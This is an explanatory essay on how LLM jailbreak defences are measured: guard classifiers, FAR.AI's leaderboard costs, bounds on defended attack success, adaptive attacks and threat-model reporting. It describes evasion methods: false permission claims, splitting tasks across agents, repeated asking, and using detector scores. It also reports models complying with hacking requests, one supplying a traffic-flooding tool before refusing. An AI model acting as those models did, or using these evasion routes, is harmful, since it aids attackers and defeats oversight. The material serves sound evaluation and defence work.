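"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders want the same help. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests near the boundary with harmful ones, and calls this zone the safety margin. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 low-risk requests and 20 high-risk ones. A lenient threshold might block 50 low-risk and 15 high-risk requests, while a strict one might block 400 and 19. The strict threshold stops four more high-risk requests but also refuses 350 more low-risk ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, but its post does not include the resulting false positive rate.

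Some of the boundaries are hard to detect from the text of a request. Reverse-engineering malware is classed as benign and debugging it as prohibited, though both requests might contain the same code. The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for software flaws also depends on what competing models can do. If another company releases a model that finds the same flaws, the same request can move to a lower category, and a guard trained on older examples would need an update.

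### Identical text from different people

The request "Try to get administrator access to our test server and report what you find" might come from a security consultant with a signed contract or from an intruder with a stolen password. Anthropic identifies the difference as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

A classifier that receives only this sentence has to give both people the same score. More training cannot help, because the distinction is not in the text. Adding "I have permission" does not help much either, since anyone can type it.

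Access controls use information from outside the prompt. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and ten are attackers. Blocking everyone turns away 990 legitimate users. If the developer can verify 900 of those users and give them separate access, it can block the remaining 100 people and mistakenly refuse only 90. It still stops all ten attackers, provided none passes the identity check or steals a verified account.

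Anthropic already offers the underlying model in two forms. When it released Fable 5, trusted organizations had private access to Claude Mythos, which AI Safety Newsletter describes as the version without safeguards. Whether a model answers a request may therefore depend mainly on the user's contract.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, argue that refusing a legitimate security request is also a failure. They work for Scale AI, which sells red-team testing. On 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. These figures do not show how often the models refused legitimate requests.

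Anthropic also lists safety training and offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards. Offline monitoring examines activity after the model has answered, so it cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it can use patterns across many requests that a check on a single prompt would miss. An outside tester is unlikely to learn much about this monitoring, though losing an account might reveal something about it.

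### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model has similar weaknesses. It then proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026).

The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

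- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill an attacker who knows the method needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, even if it works every time. Otherwise, the assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower.

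Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today doesn't help them because every scanner already detects it. The attack success rate (ASR) could be the same in both cases.

The scale would help companies and governments discuss the same jailbreak in the same terms, but assigning scores still requires judgement. Anthropic also has an interest in how the scale works, since giving weight to breadth supports its argument that the government overreacted to a narrow jailbreak. The provision for raising a jailbreak's level reduces this concern somewhat, because it lets a narrow method rank high if it exposes one exceptionally dangerous flaw.

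By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed its own rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

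### The same attacks on four companies' models

Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that published a comparison of four companies' safeguards in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke public jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as role-play settings and text encodings. They built 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

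The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers tested every combination on eight requests per domain, dropped those that succeeded on fewer than half, and repeated the process with 24 new requests. They then tested the remaining combinations on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

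| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. The domains where random attacks did well were usually those where the expert's attacks did even better.

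In the first round, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while the other two models ran at a high one. According to the researchers, more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have helped the attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that resisted them.

An attack counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that the answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The labelled sample contained no real successes against Claude or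 GPT models, so it provides no estimate of how often the judges miss successes against those models.

### What a price adds to a success rate

An average attack success rate (ASR) does not show whether an attacker can find a reliable method and reuse it. Suppose 100 attacks have an average ASR of 5% on each of two models. On the first model, every attack works on 5% of requests, so none is reliable. On the second, five attacks always work and the other 95 never do. An attacker who tries them in random order on the second model will find one that always works after about 17 tries on average.

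Cost captures this difference, along with the price of the queries. Timm and colleagues describe it roughly as:

cost ≈ price per attempt × methods tried before one works × attempts per method

If an attempt costs 10 cents, an attacker needs 20 attempts to judge a method, and one method in 16 is reliable, finding a reliable method costs about $32. A better guard raises this cost by making reliable methods rarer, and a higher price per query would raise it even if the guard did not improve.

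The leaderboard's main figures are the amount the researchers spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, wants to confirm that it is reliable, and gains little from near-copies of the same idea. Excluding biology, where random search found no universal jailbreaks, this second estimate ranged from $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. "Under $300" is therefore correct for Gemini on the first measure but not on the second. The ranking was the same on both.

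The $14,200 minimum for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a standard rule for experiments with no successes. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would. The paper gives the same minimum for Grok and Gemini in biology. The formula uses each model's own query price, so it is odd that all four results are identical. The figure is better read as the limit of the test than as a price for any one model.

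FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the paper's result for Grok. It describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the paper required success in only one domain and found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

The dollar figures also exclude the labour of building FAR.AI's software and the risk that the provider notices hundreds of suspicious requests and closes the account. A real attacker could therefore pay more, or could pay less by copying a working method from a forum.

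### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It asks developers to use reasonable, current defences so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can choose how to meet it, but Timm and colleagues recommend several layers:

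- monitors on the model's hidden reasoning
- monitors on its activations
- separate input and output filters that take the conversation's history into account
- training that gives the operator's instructions priority over the user's
- tests that combine several jailbreak methods

Of these, an application builder who rents a closed model can add only the filters and the tests.

The standard sets only a minimum, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors already stop. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks, which do not change in response to the target. It leaves out adaptive attackers because searching against a live model for every method and request would have required too many resources. The omission matters, as shown by the expert attackers who broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

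### What an outsider can observe

When a request fails, an outside tester can usually tell whether the service rejected it before the model ran or the model wrote a refusal. Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service rejected them before the model ran. Where their two sets of requests gave different rates, the table shows both.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
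|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 81%, 100% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 3%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3%, 8% | 0% | 20%, 3% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 6%, 11% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 81%, 94% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain where all four services blocked most requests before the model ran. It is also the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak for any service. This is consistent with input filters helping. But GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked few requests about chemicals or explosives at this stage, and every combination still failed against it. The model's safety training, a monitor on its activations or a check on its output could be responsible, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

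Fable 5's 100% score is impressive only if the service does not block harmless requests at a similar rate. The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether a guard blocks them too, as Prompt Guard did in Xin and colleagues' test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones and includes common jailbreak methods.

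Newer models have appeared since July. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt on chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates cannot be converted into FAR.AI's costs because they do not show whether the same method would work on the next request.

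In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organization GovAI recommends that companies publish results on shared benchmarks, including false positive rates, for each major form in which they offer a model. A single result for "Claude" or "GPT" could hide large differences between a public chatbot and a version for vetted researchers. GovAI also points out that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release, which a developer would rely on to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones.

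## What a jailbreak paper must say about the defence

The same attack succeeds at different rates against different guards, so a research paper, like a company's benchmark score, can hide differences between systems. One test in Xin and colleagues' study of six filters shows how large these differences can be.

### One attack, three results

The attack, TAP, works much like PAIR. One language model rewrites a harmful request in several ways, a second discards the versions that look least promising, and the target answers the rest. The target in this test was Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Without a filter, TAP obtained harmful answers for 98% of the 417 requests.

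With a filter on both the prompt and the answer, the pass rate was 55% for InjecGuard, 28% for OpenAI's moderation service and 8% for Llama Guard. A pass rate is not an attack success rate (ASR), but together with the 98%, these figures limit what the defended system's ASR could have been.

Call the ASR without a filter *a* and the pass rate *p*. An attempt beats the defended system only if it belongs to two groups at once: the attempts that work on the bare model and the attempts that no filter flags. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group. And if the two shares add up to more than 1, the groups must overlap by at least the excess. So:

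max(0, a + p − 1) ≤ defended ASR ≤ min(a, p)

Without a guard, TAP worked for about 409 of the 417 requests and failed for the other 8. About 33 attempts got past Llama Guard. Between 25 and 33 harmful answers therefore reached the user, or 6% to 8% of the requests, depending on how many of the 8 failures were among those 33 attempts.

The table gives the bounds for all three guards, and for the same attack on GPT-4o, where it worked less often.

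| Guard | Pass rate, Mistral-7B | Defended ASR, Mistral-7B | Pass rate, GPT-4o | Defended ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98% | | 41% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 53% to 55% | 63% | 4% to 41% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 28% | 26% to 28% | 35% | 0% to 35% |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 6% to 8% | 28% | 0% to 28% |

A paper could therefore correctly report that TAP succeeds against Mistral-7B 98%, about 54%, about 27% or about 7% of the time, depending on the system tested. All three guards flagged 5% or 6% of the harmless requests, so strictness does not explain the gap between them.

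The bounds for Mistral-7B are tight only because TAP almost always worked on it. The gap between the bounds is the smallest of a, p, 1 − a and 1 − p, so it is widest when both rates are near one half. For GPT-4o with InjecGuard, the bounds run from 4% to 41%, so the guard might have stopped anywhere from none to nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The product of the two rates, 26% in that case, is accurate only if the guard misses successful and failed attempts equally often. Xin and colleagues noticed that when attacks on the two Llama models in their study did succeed, the prompts and answers tended to be harder to detect. For those models, the product would probably be too low.

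For the six targets other than Mistral-7B, the paper gives only the separate rates. The researchers already had verdicts from both the judge and the filter for every attempt, so they could have published the joint count of harmful, unflagged attempts without further experiments.

The defended ASR also depends on whether the guard checks prompts, answers or both. InjecGuard flagged 27% of TAP's prompts for Mistral-7B, so as an input filter alone it would have let 73% through, and the defended ASR would have been 71% to 73%. Checking the answers as well lowered this by 18 percentage points. OpenAI's service flagged 34% of the answers, but its output check lowered the ASR by only about one point because nearly all of those answers came from prompts it had already flagged.

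### What the attacker knows

Xin and colleagues produced all of these figures by running every filter on the same set of finished prompts. TAP had revised those prompts in response to the target model's answers but received no information from the guards, so the attack was adaptive only towards the target model.

The word "adaptive" often obscures this distinction. Another attack in the same study is called Adaptive Attack because it adjusts a suffix to the target model. It worked 99% of the time on Mistral-7B without a guard, but its pass rate was zero with each of the three guards in the table. The guards may be strong, or nobody may have tried to get this attack past them. The experiments with the N-gram filter are a reason for caution, since a similar suffix search recovered most of its success once the researchers adjusted it to the filter.

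Kerckhoffs's principle applies to such cases. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Enemies capture equipment and bribe clerks, and an army can change a key in minutes but needs years to replace a cipher. Designers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the design, but they don't have to publish anything.

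The principle is harder to apply to a guard than to a cipher, because most guards have no equivalent of a key. An operator can keep the threshold or the training examples secret, but an attacker learns something about both from every blocked or accepted prompt. SmoothLLM's random character changes are closer to a key, since nobody can predict them. Erase-and-Check fully satisfies the principle, but only for short suffixes.

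Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the principle to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacker knows the design of the system and has plenty of computing power. What varies is access, at three levels:

| Level | What the attacker can obtain |
|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights, internal states and gradients |
| Black-box with scores | Its outputs, and a score or probability for each possible token or label |
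| Black-box, generation only | The final text or label and nothing else |

AlcaTRAz's three attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. This knowledge is independent of their level of access, so a paper that states only the level of access has not fully described its attacker.

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of the 12 defences they tested and defeated them all, most with a success rate above 90%. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

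This result needs careful reading when the defence is a guard model. Four of the 12 defences were detectors that screen text for the target. The automated attack on them aimed at prompt injection, not jailbreaks, and it received the detector's confidence score along with each verdict. That score helps an attacker a great deal, and ordinary users rarely see it. Suppose a guard blocks anything above 0.5, and two versions of a prompt score 0.97 and 0.62. An attacker who sees the scores can tell that the second version came closer to passing, whereas refusals alone would show only that both failed.

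How realistic this access is depends on the guard. Anyone can run Llama Guard or Prompt Guard locally and read its scores, so an operator who uses one of them unmodified should assume that attackers have those scores. Attackers can learn much less about a private classifier behind a company's own chatbot.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who collectively succeeded in every scenario tested, even with limited information and feedback. Hiding a detector's scores therefore does not make it safe, though it may slow an attacker down. In the part of the test that directly compared the participants with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%. This comparison somewhat favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

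One experiment measures how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON protects against prompt injection by running the model twice and comparing its actions, and it relies on a hidden prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. An attack that did not take MELON into account succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time. Most of the attacks therefore would have worked without that knowledge, but having it cut the failure rate by about four-fifths, from 24% to 5%.

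Several filters in a row can fail in the same way. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a pipeline of input and output filters that at first held the attack success rate on a set of catastrophic requests to 0%. They then reached 71% with a black-box attack designed for layered defences.

Results like these show that a defence can fail, but they don't measure how often it will. Nasr and colleagues say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break, so they gave their attacker a large computing budget. Even if attacks succeed 90% of the time under those conditions, the same guard could still stop nearly everyone who tries to jailbreak a chatbot on an ordinary day.

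A failed attack also doesn't prove that a defence is secure, because another attacker might succeed, and one success is enough to prove the defence breakable. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence's inventors should try as hard as they can to break it themselves. They criticize reusing fixed lists of old attack prompts, and running a general attack program on a small budget without tailoring it to the defence. Such a program can look adaptive because it revises its prompts as it runs. The three attack programs that Yin and colleagues used against DoubtProbe were run this way.

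### Attackers who do not adapt

Static tests remain useful mainly because many attackers do not study the guard first. In August 2026, the security company Cisco published an analysis of prompt logs from people who had used AI tools for hacking and fraud. The logs came from computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

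Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* reports no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Across models and platforms, the user usually claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos concludes that the safeguards gave little protection, even though hardly anyone had made a serious effort to get around them.

A fixed set of prompts can represent people who do not adapt, so the results of a static test are some evidence about real misuse, but only if the prompts resemble what such people write. Many static tests consist of optimized suffixes, ciphers and long role-plays, and Talos found little that resembled them. A guard could block every prompt in such a test and still accept a plain request with a false claim of permission. Karne's indirectly worded questions are probably closer to what these people write than GCG's strings are.

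Suppose 100 people attack a chatbot and five of them adapt their attacks to its defence. If a static attack works 5% of the time and an adapted one 90%, about nine people succeed, and roughly half of them are among the five who adapted. Whether the static or the adaptive test result matters more depends on the harm. An operator dealing with spam cares about the total number of successes. But if the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands, a single success may be too many, and the person who finds a working method can share it with the 95 who didn't adapt.

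Some of the people in the logs did adapt. One was refused, switched to a model without safety training and did the work there. Another group divided its campaigns among more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the full objective, and Talos found little or no sign that the safeguards reacted. A filter that reads each request alone sees very little evidence of the objective when the work is split this way, as it is in the decomposition attacks that conversation monitors are meant to catch.

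Others kept asking. In the 64 sessions one operator left behind, the assistant sometimes demanded written authorization and sometimes accepted a short claim to own the website. A test that sends each prompt once would underestimate what such a person can get, even though the operator had no theory of the guard and so was not adapting in Nasr and colleagues' sense.

A success rate per prompt can also mislead. In one conversation in the logs, a user wanted a tool for flooding servers with traffic. The model refused repeatedly, but only after it had supplied the basic program. Someone who scored that conversation turn by turn would count a long run of refusals and might call the defence a success.

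Talos gives no success or refusal rates, only descriptions such as "most". People who leave their logs on an open server are probably less careful than average, so skilled attackers are likely to be underrepresented. The logs concern hacking and fraud through coding tools, so they may be poor evidence about requests for biological weapons, which developers screen much more strictly. The logs also can't show whether a refusal came from a guard model or from the target's own training. Talos could not always tell criminals from security testers with a real contract, and a guard reading their prompts has the same difficulty.

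### Threat models that software can read

Readers can weigh static and adaptive results properly only if the paper states which kind it reports. *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a declarative threat model, which states such assumptions in a form that software can process. Researchers describe the attacker and the defender in fixed fields, and a test program reads its settings from configuration files instead of from values scattered through its code.

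Their attacker has six fields and their defender five. For TAP against Llama Guard in Xin and colleagues' study, a profile might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A harmful answer to a given request |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box access to the target |
| Attacker's capability | Two helper models, one to write prompts and one to select them |
| Need for stealth | None during the search, since no filter was present |
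| Interaction | A single prompt |
| Attacker's budget | The settings of the attack's official code |
| Defender's goal | Detection |
| Place of the defence | Input and output |
| Defender's knowledge of the attack | Unclear, since the training data may include similar prompts |
| Defender's adaptivity | None; the guard stays the same |
| Defender's budget | 0.028 seconds per sample |

The format makes omissions easier to notice than they are in prose, because a missing entry, such as the attacker's budget, leaves an empty field. Software can also enforce some of the entries. For example, Hong and colleagues' toolkit blocks attacks that need gradients when it can reach the model only through a company's interface.

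The fourth row would change if TAP ran in that toolkit, where the defence wraps the target and every query goes through it, including those an attack makes during its search. TAP would then get feedback on which attempts the guard had blocked and could avoid similar ones. Both experiments would carry the label "TAP, Mistral-7B, Llama Guard", but the toolkit run would test the guard against an attacker who gets feedback from it, while the other would test it only against finished prompts.

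Papers can fill in the same fields and still use the same terms differently. Hong and colleagues call an attacker who can see confidence scores "gray-box", while Nasr and colleagues call the same attacker black-box with scores. A reader who sees "black-box" in an abstract therefore can't tell whether the attacker saw scores. The knowledge field also has no place for what the attacker knows about the defence, only for access to the model, although knowledge of the defence matters most under Kerckhoffs's principle.

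The entries can also be wrong. The first version of Hong and colleagues' paper lists the attack IFSJAttack as black-box, and a later version lists it as requiring white-box access. Hong and colleagues complain that public collections of jailbreak prompts rarely record what the attacker needed to know or spend. Their own collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts has columns for the system prompt, the user prompt, the source and two yes-or-no labels, but none for knowledge or cost.

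The later version reduces an experiment to five parts: target model, attack, defence, set of harmful requests, and judge. Two results are directly comparable only if all five parts and their settings match. Few pairs of published results would meet this rule. Even the three guards in the TAP example meet it only because one team ran them on the same prompts with the same judge.

That version also includes runs with no attack, which are needed to interpret an ASR. Five open-weight models gave a harmful answer to the original request but not to the attacked version in 20.3% of cases, against 4.2% for six commercial models. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the smaller models to follow. An attack can therefore have a low success rate because it made the request too hard to follow, and a reader who lacks the no-attack rate might credit the model's safety training or the guard instead.

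### What to report

The TAP calculation shows that the most useful single number is the defended ASR, counted per attempt. Readers need six other facts to interpret it.

1. **The guard and its version.** Without this, nobody can repeat the test or judge whether the result still applies. A familiar name is not enough, as the uncertainty over Xin and colleagues' Llama Guard shows. In Hong and colleagues' toolkit, the "perplexity filter" scores the target's answers, whereas the paper it comes from scored prompts, and the "input filter" is a list of words such as "bomb" and "kill". A result for a hosted guard also needs a date.

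2. **What the guard sees.** If a guard misses an attack, the reader cannot otherwise tell whether it analysed the text badly or never received the part that mattered. In Xin and colleagues' formula, the output check gets the answer without the prompt, and they limited answers to 512 tokens, so anything harmful beyond that point was invisible to the filter and the judge alike. For multi-turn attacks, they write that the filters could detect "the final harmful conversation". This suggests that the filters read a finished dialogue, not each turn as it arrived.

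3. **The threshold and the false positive rate.** Without them, a reader cannot distinguish good detection from blanket refusal. Prompt Guard let through 2% of TAP's attempts on Mistral-7B, so the defended ASR was at most 2%, by far the best result of any guard apart from o3. But this is the guard that flagged every harmless request, and switching the chatbot off would have worked even better. The paper should also describe the harmless prompts, on which the false positive rate depends heavily.

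4. **The feedback that the attacker receives.** This determines whether the attacker in the experiment resembles anyone who could attack the real product. The guard might give no sign, a refusal that looks like the model's own, an explicit notice that it blocked the prompt, or a score. The paper should also state whether the attack's search ran with the guard in place. If it leaves this out, a low ASR could mean that the guard withstood an attack or that it only met prompts written for a different system.

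5. **The query budget.** An ASR of zero after ten queries per request and an ASR of zero after 100,000 are very different findings, and without the budget they look the same. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix of 20 tokens. Few people could send that many to a commercial chatbot unnoticed. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a limited budget kept them from attacking the commercial models extensively, so their low rates for those models may partly reflect how little they could try. Papers also need to define a query. A TAP prompt that reaches the target is one query if only calls to the target count, but at least three if the calls to the two helper models count as well, as they do in Hong and colleagues' toolkit.

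6. **The judge.** The reader cannot know what "success" meant without the judge's identity, instructions and cut-off. Xin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10, but their description of the set-up does not give the rating at which an answer counted as harmful. A stricter cut-off would change the bounds too. If it lowered TAP's ASR on bare Mistral-7B from 98% to 80%, the range for InjecGuard would widen from 53%–55% to 35%–55%.

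The judge matters even more when the attack is adaptive, because a program that searches for high scores may find text that misleads an automated judge instead of answers that would help a criminal. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Hong and colleagues scored every run with three automated judges in the later version of their paper. One defence, a safety prompt that its inventors had optimized against known attacks, lowered or raised the attack success rate depending on the judge.
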